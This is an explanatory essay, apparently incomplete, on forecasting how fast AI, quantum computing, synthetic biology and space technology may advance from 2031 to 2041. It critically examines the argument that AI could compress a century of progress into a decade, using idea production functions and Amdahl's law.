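# Forecasting the pace of change over the next five to fifteen years in AI, quantum computing, synthetic biology and space

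## What the forecast covers and how the pace of change is measured

Technological forecasting estimates when a technology will reach a given level of performance, cost or use, and how likely each date is. Most forecasts extend a measured trend, such as the falling price of solar panels or the rising density of computer chips. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes that method less reliable. If AI systems come to do much of the world's research, trends may steepen in AI and in any other field where progress depends on research. Opinions differ on how much. Some economists think it possible that AI will turn out to be one more useful information technology, while some philosophers expect it to deliver a hundred years of progress within ten.

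The forecast covers AI, quantum computing, synthetic biology and space over the next five to fifteen years, which from December 2026 means the end of 2031 to the end of 2041. The start of that period is much easier to forecast than the end, because engineers are already designing a good part of the hardware that will be in service in 2031, and a forecaster can ask them about it. For most of the hardware of 2041, there is nobody to ask yet.

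### Invention, diffusion and social change

Invention has happened once a capability exists, even if only in one laboratory. Diffusion is the spread of the technology through firms, institutions and daily life. Social change has happened when the technology has changed work, law, power or daily life. These can move at very different speeds, so a forecast can be right about the month of an invention but mislead readers about how many people will use it or how it will affect their jobs.

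The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to transform society over decades, add a step between invention and diffusion. They call this step innovation, which means turning the invention into a useful product. A review of their work in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, gives an example from law. A new large language model (the kind of AI that produces text) is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on the model is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool. Social change would come later, for example when firms hire fewer junior lawyers or courts rewrite their rules on filings.

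Each stage has its own measures. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of lecture slides, Narayanan pairs new methods with benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do), products with uplift studies (which compare people working with and without the tool), early adoption with surveys, and the later reorganisation of firms and laws with economic indicators. Measures of a single stage can still seem to conflict. Narayanan cites early figures in which about 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet the technology accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Both figures describe adoption, but the first is a share of people and the second is a share of time.

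Narayanan and Kapoor also think that the early stages are easier to predict. Their essay *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 published a year-by-year forecast of AI up to 2026. They judge his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he has conceded. One forecast by one person is weak evidence, and the conclusion suits their thesis. But it is plausible, because social effects depend on how millions of people respond to a technology, which nobody can infer from its technical specification.

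### The compression factor

The compression factor measures a change of pace. It is the number of years that progress would have taken at the earlier rate, divided by the number of calendar years it actually takes. A factor of 1 means the pace has not changed, and a century of progress in a decade is a factor of 10.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on advanced AI, describes a pilot study that asked forecasters about a factor above 1. The question was whether AI could, over the next few years, advance as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be a factor of 3. The forecasters put the chance at 18% in scenarios where AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar forecast from August 2025, in which experts and superforecasters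 (people with an unusually good record of prediction) gave an 8% to 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms, would triple by 2029. The two reports probably draw on the same survey, so they should not count as two pieces of evidence. The answers also predate every AI model of 2026.

A factor below 1 means a slowdown. If ten calendar years bring only the progress that four years used to bring, the factor is 0.4. Air traffic control is a real example of a slowdown, though nobody has estimated its factor. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the evident drawbacks of failing to modernise. Aviation authorities could buy better equipment, so the slowdown here is in diffusion rather than invention.

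A forecast of "a century of progress in a decade" means little without the earlier rate of progress. Much of the current talk of such a speed-up comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. The paper uses total factor productivity, the part of economic output that growth in labour and capital does not explain, and takes its normal growth as 1.25% a year. A hundred years at that rate multiplies productivity by about three and a half, so a century in a decade requires growth of roughly 13% a year. Another footnote uses 1.5%, which compounds to a multiple of about 4.4 over a hundred years.

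The average pace also depends on when the acceleration starts. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that their fast decade begins soon after human parity, the point at which AI systems together contribute as much research effort as all human researchers, and that technology may take a few years to respond. Suppose that parity arrives at the end of 2035 and the lag is three years. The window of 2031 to 2041 would then hold seven ordinary years and three years at ten times the ordinary pace. That makes 37 years of progress in ten, an average of 3.7 times the ordinary pace, with all of the acceleration in the last three years.

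### The last century at ten times the speed

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate a tenfold increase in the pace of change by imagining the developments of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. The first people walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The United Nations, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union are all founded in less than eight months.

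In MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, happens in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. The Soviet naval officer Vasili Arkhipov has less than an hour to persuade his captain, who wrongly believes that war has begun, not to launch a nuclear torpedo. MacAskill and Moorhouse also quote Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations and wrote that if the Americans had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

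Taken literally, this version is impossible. Soviet ships could not have crossed the Atlantic in a tenth of the time, and if every process sped up equally, including people's thoughts, history would take the same course and finish sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the second point themselves and offer a variant in which technology advances as it did from 1925 to 2025, but people are awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, a tenth of a normal waking day, which leaves them less time to deliberate.

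The variant is closer to what AI might bring. At a factor of 10, the missile crisis would still take about 13 days, since ships and diplomats would move at their usual speed, but 130 days' worth of new technology would arrive in that time. A four-year presidential term would contain forty years' worth, roughly the time between the first atomic bomb and the personal computer. Fixed schedules would also make it harder for decisions to keep up. American law requires the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, to announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and during the Covid-19 pandemic a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out. MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that human decisions would struggle to keep up with the faster world, not that it would be worse, and the variant supports that claim much better than the 31-hour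 crisis does.

### Growth rates, doubling times and experience curves

Much of the evidence on pace consists of growth rates or doubling times, each of which can be calculated from the other. If a quantity multiplies by *r* each year, its doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln *r*. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year (*r* = 1.04), which gives a doubling time of almost 18 years. They estimate that the research effort of AI systems would grow at least 25-fold a year if the trends of early 2025 continued, doubling about every two and a half months.

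Over five to fifteen years, a modest error in a doubling time leads to a very large error in the forecast. In March 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse reported that the length of machine-learning task that leading AI models could generally complete was doubling roughly every seven months. Later measurements show faster doubling. Over ten years, a quantity that doubles every seven months grows about 145,000-fold, while one that doubles every ten months grows about 4,000-fold. A forecaster with two years of noisy data may be unable to tell these trends apart.

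A quantity that doubles every two years has a compression factor of 1 for as long as that doubling time holds. Its absolute gains grow each year, which is easy to mistake for acceleration. A compression factor of 10 would cut the doubling time from two years to about ten weeks.

Costs call for another tool, the experience curve, in which unit cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. The aerospace engineer Theodore Paul Wright noticed the pattern in aircraft manufacture in 1936. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017), a paper on investing in technologies whose costs follow such curves, sets out the standard form:

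*c* = *c*₀ × (*z* / *z*₀)^(−α)

Here *c* is the unit cost, *z* is cumulative production, *c*₀ and *z*₀ are their starting values, and α measures how strongly unit cost falls as cumulative production grows. The learning rate is the percentage fall in unit cost each time cumulative production doubles, and equals 1 − 2^(−α). Our World in Data, a research publication, gives a learning rate of 20% for solar panels, which corresponds to an α of about 0.32.

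Small differences in the learning rate make a large difference to price over many doublings of capacity. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that the price of solar power per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. A 100,000-fold increase is between 16 and 17 doublings. If each doubling cut the price by 20%, the price would have fallen about 40-fold. For it to fall 200-fold, either the learning rate was nearer 27% or capacity grew by far more than 100,000-fold.

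In Wright's law, costs fall because production accumulates, so if factories stand idle for a decade, the law predicts no fall. This has been hard to verify in practice. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) shows that cumulative production has tended to grow along a smooth exponential, and when it does, Wright's law gives almost the same predictions as a simple rule in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. The predictions differ substantially only when production growth changes sharply, as it could in the 2030s if robots begin to build factories and output jumps. Past data are little help in judging which rule would hold in that case.

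*The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of machines that make hydrogen by splitting water, describes further difficulties in forecasting new technologies: the components of one product can become cheaper through different mechanisms, some learning stays local while some spreads worldwide, and forecasters have to guess whether progress on one design carries over to its rivals. All of these difficulties apply to quantum computers. Manufacturers have built few of these machines, and have used several incompatible designs.

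### Why the four fields belong together, and why they need four yardsticks

Quantum computers store information in quantum states. They use the behaviour of those states to solve certain problems, such as simulating molecules or factoring large numbers, in far fewer steps than any known method on an ordinary computer. Errors are frequent in the physical units of information, called qubits, so engineers combine many of them into one reliable logical qubit.

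Synthetic biologists design and write DNA to give cells or molecules new functions, such as enabling yeast to produce an ingredient of a medicine. In each cycle of work, they design a sequence, build it, test it in living material and use the result to improve the next design.

The space sector consists of rockets, satellites and other spacecraft, and the services that use them, such as navigation, communications and Earth observation. Almost everything in the sector depends on the price of reaching orbit.

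Quantum computing, synthetic biology and space have little in common except that AI can serve as an input to research in all three. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) sorts inventions by their lasting effect on productivity. The light bulb raised productivity once, and its boost to growth faded once everyone had one. The electric dynamo set off a long series of further inventions. The microscope made research more efficient, so economists call it an "invention of a method of invention". Baily and colleagues find substantial evidence that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope, but they add that such technologies have historically taken a long time to integrate into the economy.

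Biology already has an example in AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that has predicted more than 200 million protein structures. AI could also speed up discovery in a less obvious way, by connecting ideas from different specialities. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), an analysis of defence planning, cites research on important new materials which found that discovery slowed by more than 50% on average, and in some cases by over a decade, when the people who knew the necessary concepts were several acquaintances apart. An AI system trained on the literature of both specialities can combine those concepts without the specialists having to meet.

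The other three fields affect AI less than AI affects them. AI progress depends on chips, electricity, data and algorithms, and the other fields currently supply little of these. Quantum computers may one day help to design better chip materials, and several companies propose data centres in orbit, but AI developers do not depend on either. A forecaster who is too optimistic about AI, and who assumes that AI will speed up the other fields, will therefore be too optimistic about all four.

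Each field nevertheless needs its own unit of progress.

| Field | Unit of progress | What the unit leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a system completes at a stated success rate | Performance on messy work outside tests |
| Quantum computing | Number of logical qubits, together with their error rate | How many problems are worth running on the machine |
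| Synthetic biology | Cost and calendar time of one design, build and test cycle | Whether the product works in a patient, a field or a factory |
| Space | Cost per kilogram delivered to low Earth orbit | The cost and usefulness of what the rocket carries |

These units cannot be converted into one another. Halving the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit immediately helps every satellite operator a little, but doubling the number of logical qubits may help nobody until the machine is large enough for some useful calculation, such as breaking a code.

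Economic output is an unreliable common measure of progress because a sector's share of the economy can shrink when its productivity grows fastest. American farming became much more productive over the twentieth century, food became cheap, and agriculture fell to less than 1% of the economy. Averaging progress across fields can hide the slow ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that their "century in a decade" could happen with no progress in medicine, provided that mathematics, computer science and other fields that need few experiments moved fast enough.

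## The argument that AI could compress a century of progress into a decade

The case for a compression factor of 10 is based on the number of researchers. The world has roughly ten million, and that number grows slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI's equivalent in human researchers is growing far more quickly, that it will continue to do so after matching the human total, and that technology will advance much faster as a result. Any of these claims could be wrong. The last also requires a model of how research produces technology, and the predicted speedup depends heavily on which model is used.

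### Counting AI systems as researchers

Research effort is the total cognitive work that people and AI systems devote to research, measured in human-researcher equivalents. An AI system that does the work of fifty people working remotely counts as fifty researchers. At human parity, AI systems contribute as much research effort as people do, so adding them has the same effect as doubling the human workforce.

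MacAskill and Moorhouse's 4% growth rate for human researchers is unlikely to rise much, because world population grows by only about 1% a year and that rate is falling.

They get their figure of 25-fold annual growth for AI by multiplying two trends. The hardware available for running AI models grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of given ability fell about tenfold a year. A company that used both gains to run more copies of the same model could run 25 times as many a year later. The evidence for the tenfold fall is mostly a price comparison. In late 2022 OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) for a version of GPT-3.5. By early 2025 a small open model with a higher score on a broad knowledge test cost about $0.04.

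MacAskill and Moorhouse say that AI effort is growing 600 times faster than human effort. They are comparing percentages, since AI effort grows 25-fold a year, or 2,400%, and human effort grows 4%. If we compare doubling times instead, AI effort is growing about 80 times faster. The choice of measure matters for their claim that research effort would still grow far more rapidly than before if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100. The claim is true, because a hundredth of 2,400% is 24% a year, well above 4%. But at 24% a year, total effort would rise less than ninefold in a decade, which on their own model of technology would produce about 19 years of progress, far short of a century.

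The 25-fold figure also leaves out gains from smarter models, which would raise it. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that developers use every gain to run more copies, when they could run fewer but smarter ones. In some fields, exceptional researchers are hundreds of times more productive than their colleagues. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest chess player, beat a team of tens of thousands who voted on each move with advice from four world-class players. If one outstanding researcher can likewise outperform many weaker ones, counting copies understates the contribution of better models.

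### The same trends in late 2026

The hardware trend has held up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The total stock roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will eventually grow at about the same rate. Growth in additions may be slowing further, but the signs are not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for a new generation of chips.

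Efficiency is harder to check. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at fixed performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the performance level chosen. Tenfold is near the bottom of that range. But these are the costs of matching an older model's test score, and a cheaper model that does so may still be worse at research.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also give a theoretical reason to expect running costs to fall tenfold a year, but it is weaker evidence than the prices. In the main text they say that doubling effective training compute roughly halves the cost of running a model of given ability. Since effective training compute was growing at least tenfold a year, running costs should fall about tenfold. But in a footnote they say that for language models it takes four times the effective training compute to double running efficiency. In that case running costs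 would fall only about threefold a year, and AI effort would grow about 8-fold a year rather than 25-fold, which is still very fast.

### The decade begins at parity

MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario assumes that AI reaches parity just as limits on electric power stop training runs from growing. It also assumes no software feedback loop, in which AI speeds up its own improvement without extra hardware. Efficiency then improves 2.5-fold a year and the hardware for running models doubles each year, so AI effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade. Their recap gives ten billion-fold for this scenario, but the components multiply to ten million. The aggressive scenario includes the feedback loop and keeps growth at 25-fold a year, or about a hundred trillion-fold over the decade.

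Both scenarios start when AI reaches human parity. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse thought this was likely within two decades and possible in well under one. If it happened in the early 2040s, that would fit their forecast, but the whole decade of rapid progress would fall outside the period from 2031 to 2041.

AI could be doing just 1% of the world's research a year or two before it matches human researchers, provided that AI systems can already do every part of the work. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine starting with AI equivalent to 100,000 expert human researchers. To match ten million people, this AI workforce would have to grow a hundredfold, which would take about 17 months at 25-fold growth a year and a little under three years at fivefold.

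### From research effort to technology

More researchers produce more research, but less than proportionally, because some duplicate each other's work and because the easy discoveries run out as a field advances. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured the second effect in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). According to MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary, the effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while technology kept advancing at roughly the same rate.

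The standard model puts both effects into one equation, called an idea production function:

growth rate of *A* = *a* · *S*^λ · *A*^(−β)

*A* is the level of technology, *S* is research effort and *a* is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. At λ = 1 there is no duplication, and twice the effort brings twice the speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse follow Bloom and colleagues in using λ = 0.75, at which a hundredfold increase in effort makes research only about 30 times faster. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. They set β at 2.4, so each time technology doubles, about nine times as many researchers are needed to keep it growing at the same rate.

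If effort grows steadily at a rate *n*, technology eventually grows at a steady rate of λ*n*/β. With *n* = 4%, that is the normal 1.25% a year. A "century" of progress here means a hundred years of growth at that rate.

MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would take at least a 600-fold increase in research effort. They get this figure by assuming that effort jumps about 21-fold on the first day, making progress ten times faster immediately, and then grows by 40% a year. They acknowledge that the initial jump lowers the total increase required, and estimate that without it effort would have to double every year, rising about 1,000-fold over the decade. In their conservative scenario, research effort increases ten-million-fold, which they calculate would bring more than three hundred years of progress in the decade.

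### How much duplicated work matters

There is an exact way to work out the requirement when effort grows smoothly. The equation implies that *A*^β rises each year in proportion to *S*^λ. So *A*^β is a running total of all past research, discounted for duplication, and the fast decade has to add as much to that total as an ordinary century would. If effort grew at a steady rate *n* in the past and grows at *m* during the fast decade (both as continuous rates), the condition is:

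e^(100λ*n*) − 1 = (*n*/*m*) · (e^(10λ*m*) − 1)

β has dropped out. Harder ideas slow the ordinary century and the fast decade alike, so they affect how much technology a century contains but not how much extra effort it takes to compress one. This removes the most common objection to the argument, that ideas are getting harder to find, provided that they keep getting harder at the same rate. If technology ran into a ceiling in the middle of the fast decade, the result would no longer hold.

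The requirement then depends on λ. These figures use *n* = 4%:

| λ | Rise in effort needed over the decade | Growth needed each year | Progress in the conservative scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 900-fold | 2.0-fold | about 310 years |
| 0.75 | about 2,700-fold | 2.2-fold | about 280 years |
| 0.5 | about 27,000-fold | 2.8-fold | about 220 years |
| 0.25 | about 32 million-fold | 5.6-fold | about 86 years |

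At λ = 0.75, fitting a century of progress into a decade requires about 2,700 times the effort, well above the 600 or 1,000 that MacAskill and Moorhouse give. Doubling effort every year would produce about 81 years of progress. Their conservative scenario still easily meets the requirement, and would do so until λ falls to about 0.27. At 0.25 it falls slightly short, but the 86 years of progress it produces in ten would be nearly as disruptive as a hundred.

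The limited evidence puts λ higher than that. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite work by Charles Jones and John Williams that suggests a value above 0.5. They also cite Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who argue that about half of the apparent duplication arose because research drew in less able people as it expanded. Copies of an AI model do not get less able as their number grows, so λ for AI could be closer to 1.

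But all of this evidence comes from a period when research effort rose perhaps 20-fold over several generations, and the argument applies it to a ten-million-fold rise in ten years. Nobody has observed research at anything like that scale. λ may be 0.75 for the next doubling and much lower for the twentieth, once the AI systems have done everything they can in parallel and have to wait for results.

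MacAskill and Moorhouse take up this possibility in a footnote, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. If each tenfold increase in research effort adds the same amount to the growth rate of technology, and ideas do not get harder to find, then multiplying effort by ten million raises growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, about 13 times the old rate. They concede that the case "no longer seems clear" if ideas do get harder to find.

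The footnote's 19.6% is the growth rate at the end of the decade, so it makes the decade's total progress look larger than it is. If effort grows fivefold a year from parity, growth in this version of the model takes more than seven years to pass ten times its old rate, and the whole decade brings about 70 years of progress. That would still be extraordinary, but the main calculation gave three centuries. The difference comes from a change in the shape of the curve that no existing data can rule out, and the total would be lower still if ideas became harder to find.

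### When the progress would arrive

If growth is smooth, most of the progress comes late. In the conservative scenario with λ = 0.75, about seven and a half years of progress occur in the first two years after parity and about 80 in the first five. The full century of progress takes five and a half years.

This makes any forecast for 2041 very sensitive to dates, even when forecasters agree on every parameter of the model. If parity arrived at the end of 2036 and technology responded at once, the conservative scenario would produce about 80 years of progress by the end of 2041. If technology took three years to respond, the same scenario would produce only ten or eleven years of progress over the same period.

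### Paying for the hardware

Even in the conservative scenario, the capacity of the hardware that runs AI models doubles every year for ten years after parity. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and notes that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, spending would have to grow by about 54% a year to keep capacity doubling. After ten years, it would reach about $74 trillion a year, well over half of current world output.

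Hardware could keep doubling for that long only if the economy grew enormously or chip prices fell much faster, perhaps because robots built the chip factories. Both are possible after parity, but the scenario then assumes some of the acceleration it is supposed to establish. Epoch AI similarly concludes that the largest developers cannot sustain the growth of their computing unless the world changes fundamentally soon.

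Suppose instead that hardware stops growing at parity and only efficiency improves, at the scenario's 2.5-fold a year. Effort then rises about 9,500-fold in the decade. That is still more than enough for a century of progress at λ = 0.75, but at λ = 0.5 it brings only about 83 years. The minimum λ needed to fit a century into the decade rises from 0.27 to about 0.59, which is uncomfortably close to the estimates in use. Assuming no hardware growth is a harsh test, because even a constant budget would buy more and better chips each year. The argument can hold without much growth in hardware, but it loses most of its margin for error.

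### Whether AI effort can replace human effort

The whole calculation treats a unit of AI effort as interchangeable with a human researcher. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe parity between the two in two ways, and AI could meet one without meeting the other. In the main text, AI systems at parity can perform almost all the cognitive work that human researchers do. In a footnote, parity only requires AI to add as much to research as doubling the number of human researchers would.

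If AI instantly did half of the work in every research project, and people did the other half at their old speed, researchers would finish twice as many projects. AI would then have reached parity by the footnote's definition, but running ten million times as many copies would add nothing, because people would still be doing their half. For effort to keep growing after parity, AI has to meet the main text's definition, which is much more demanding and will probably take longer.

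Measuring AI's work in human equivalents can be very misleading, as AlphaFold shows. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of research to produce what AlphaFold did in one year. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is the annual work of 150 million researchers, fifteen times as many as exist. A naive count would therefore put AI far past human parity because of AlphaFold alone. But technology as a whole did not speed up fifteenfold, because biologists need many things besides protein structures, and the hundred-millionth structure is much less useful to them than the first.

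MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this. In a revised version of the paper, they add that high scores on tests of scientific knowledge do not mean a model is close to replacing researchers, since the tests do not cover long chains of tasks or knowledge that is hard to write down. They expect developers to close the gap because the rewards are so large. This forecast about AI is reasonable, but growth in computing does not establish it.

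Physical work is a separate difficulty because laboratories and clinical trials do not multiply along with AI models. To account for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase in effort to 10,000-fold, but the increase in their conservative scenario is still a thousand times larger.

### Research's share of the computing

Even if AI becomes abundant, little of it could go to research. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that the fraction of computing used for research stays roughly constant, and in the revised version they say only that it will be "some significant fraction".

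The fraction of AI computing now used for research is unknown. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably held less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Much of the rest runs other systems, such as those that choose what people see on social media. Competition for capacity is increasing. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated in May 2026, in a newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. Scientists are using the models. Tara Abrishami reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in October 2026 that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge the use of a large language model, almost as many as acknowledge specialised tools like AlphaFold. But an acknowledgement could mean anything from a corrected paragraph to a redesigned experiment, so the figure is a poor measure of research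 effort.

The share of AI computing that goes to research matters little to the argument. If research gets 1% instead of 10%, AI effort has to grow another tenfold before parity, which takes about nine months at 25-fold a year or 17 months at fivefold. Growth then continues as before. The result would change only if the share kept falling, and very fast. If it halved every year, the conservative scenario's fivefold growth would become 2.5-fold, which still meets the requirement at λ = 0.75. After ten years, research would be getting a thousandth of its original share, and it is hard to see why companies and governments would cut it so far while it was producing such good results.

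### Whether an average can stand for progress

MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that fast progress in mathematics and computing can make up for a standstill in medicine. Whether it can depends on how people use what those fields produce.

Suppose an economy has two equal sectors, and over ten years one makes two centuries of progress, becoming about 12 times as productive, while the other makes none. If people keep dividing their spending equally between the two, overall productivity rises about 3.5-fold, which is exactly a century's worth. If they want the two products in fixed proportions, as a hospital needs both diagnoses and nurses, it rises only about 1.85-fold, or 49 years' worth. In that case, overall productivity could never exceed twice its starting level, however fast the first sector advanced, because half of the original work would remain.

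MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge the problem, but they define progress broadly enough to include scientific and intellectual advances that never appear in economic statistics. By that definition, a century's worth of mathematics done in a decade would fully count as progress, because it would be a real change in human knowledge even though most people might not notice it.

### The later case for an explosion

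Defenders of the argument have since relied less on the exact numbers and more on the persistence of the trends. Computing and efficiency have grown quickly for years, investors are spending enormous sums to sustain that growth, and it could slow a great deal without changing the forecast's outcome. Even if AI research effort only doubled each year after matching human effort, they say, the world's research workforce would in effect double annually.

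Annual doubling of AI effort is a good test because it is far below the current trend. It would still bring about 81 years of progress in the decade at λ = 0.75 and about 51 at λ = 0.5. So the defenders are right that technology would accelerate greatly even after a large slowdown in AI, as long as AI can replace researchers and the standard equation holds at such a scale. The persistence of past trends is not evidence for either condition. It is also only weak evidence that AI effort could grow 25-fold a year for a full decade, which would multiply it by 95 trillion. Some defenders offer that rate only as an illustration.

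Share prices might not rise much even if investors expected such rapid progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that very capable AI could raise companies' expected profits but also the interest rates investors use to discount them, and the second effect could cancel much of the first. This weakens an objection sceptics sometimes raise, that investors who expected such progress would already have bid up share prices.

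AI researchers are divided. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed people who had published in the field about the argument that technological progress could become more than ten times faster in less than five years if AI did nearly all research. The median respondent rated the chance that this argument is broadly correct at 41% to 60%. The median respondent also gave a 20% chance that progress would speed up dramatically within two years of machines becoming able to outperform people at every task, and an 80% chance that it would do so within thirty years. The answers had barely changed since 2016, although AI had changed a great deal, which suggests that they reflect general attitudes more than close attention to evidence.

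The two-year answer is much more cautious than the model's projection. In the model's conservative scenario, technology is already advancing about nine times faster than normal two years after parity, and machines that outperform people at every task would be well beyond parity. Someone who gives such a speed-up only a 20% chance must either expect a long lag or think that more research effort would speed up technology much less than the equation implies.

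## What experiments, equipment and human checking do to the speed-up

The standard equation has no term for waiting, so in it more research effort always adds some speed, even if a cell culture still needs a week to grow or a telescope has no free nights until spring. MacAskill and Moorhouse's 10,000-fold requirement rests on the assumption that enough AI can make up for slow physical work. If some steps cannot go any faster, the speed-up has a ceiling that no amount of research effort can raise.

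### How one slow step limits the whole

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl worked out how much faster a program runs when only part of it can use extra processors. The same algebra applies to research. Suppose that a project takes one unit of time, that nothing can shorten a share *u* of it, and that AI makes the rest run *s* times faster. The fixed part still takes *u* and the rest now takes (1 − *u*)/*s*, so the whole project runs faster by a factor of

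1 / (*u* + (1 − *u*)/*s*)

As *s* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/*u*.

| Share of time that cannot shrink (*u*) | Rest runs 10 times faster | Rest runs 100 times faster | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

A tenfold speed-up therefore requires *u* to be below 10%, however capable the AI is. If *u* is 5%, everything else has to run 19 times faster, and if *u* is 9%, it has to run 91 times faster. Because *u* is a share of the old timetable, a delay that was once too small to notice can end up limiting the speed-up. Five weeks of waiting is about 5% of a two-year project, but the project would still take five weeks if everything else were instant.

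### Faster projects and more projects

Amdahl's law, used this way, describes latency, the calendar time one project takes from start to finish. Throughput, the number of projects completed per year, can rise while latency stays the same.

Suppose a ten-month project consists of four months of reading, design and analysis and six months of experiments. If AI did the reading, design and analysis instantly, the project would take six months, a speed-up of about 1.7 times. If a funder then built nine more identical laboratories, the number of projects finished each year would rise another tenfold, but each project would still take six months.

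Extra laboratories can raise the compression factor, which counts progress per calendar year, but only while there are enough independent projects worth doing. Ten laboratories can test ten unrelated battery materials in six months. But if each project starts from the result of the one before, ten projects take five years, and nine of the laboratories are idle at any given time.

### When people are the slow step

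The part that does not speed up may be a person. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models a task as a sequence of *E* decisions that an AI agent makes on someone's behalf. On a fraction ν of them, the novel ones, the agent cannot guess what the person wants and has to be told. The person also checks the output, corrects errors and divides the task into pieces. The model makes five assumptions:

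1. The decisions are roughly independent, so one instruction does not settle many of them.
2. Each decision is either novel or routine, and the novel fraction is constant.
3. Checking requires inspection, which grows with the amount of output.
4. People already know what they want and only have to communicate it.
5. The agent does not learn during the task.

Total human effort is then *H* = (ν + *c*ᵥ + *c*ₖ + *c*ₐ) · *E*, where the three *c* terms are the human effort per decision spent on checking, correcting and dividing up the work. A better agent makes the sum in brackets smaller, perhaps ten times smaller, but doubling the task still doubles the human effort unless all four terms fall to zero.

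Liang thinks the fifth assumption is the most likely to fail. In a task of 5,000 decisions, of which a constant 30% are novel, the person has to specify 1,500. If the agent learned as it went, so that the chance of a novel decision fell in proportion to 1/*t* after *t* decisions, the person would specify about nine. Checking would still grow with the task, so human effort would stop being proportional to task size only if the third assumption failed too. That assumption already fails for work that a computer can check, such as software with a good set of tests.

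Liang also simulates tasks of 10 to 5,000 decisions and finds that human effort rises almost exactly in proportion to the number of decisions. Liang acknowledges that these simulations illustrate the model's assumptions and do not test them. The program gives every decision the same chance of being novel and adds a fixed amount of human effort each time one is, so a proportional result was almost inevitable. The evidence from real work does not settle the matter either. Liang cites a 2025 trial in which 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, but those tools are now old, and a 2026 follow-up became unreliable because programmers refused to work without AI. Even a perfect trial of that kind would show only whether AI helps with tasks of a given size, while the model is about how human effort grows as tasks get bigger.

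Liang's most useful result for forecasting is that AI can speed up a team much less than it speeds up each member. People who share a task can finish it sooner, but they have to coordinate, and AI gives them more output to fit together. In Liang's example, agents that make each person ten times as productive shorten the best possible completion time only from 100 units to 55, and the best team size falls from 100 people to 18. The exact numbers depend on how much Liang assumed coordination slows the work.

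Liang also suggests that if 90% of scientific labour is routine and 10% is a chain of insights, each building on the last, the speed-up can be at most tenfold. This matches a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could compress a century of biology into five to ten years. But Liang has no measurement to support the 10%, so the match is not evidence for either figure. The 10% would also count towards *u* only if people had to supply the insights. Liang notes that an AI system that thought a hundred times faster than a researcher could do a year of such reasoning in a few days.

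### Where the queue forms in a laboratory

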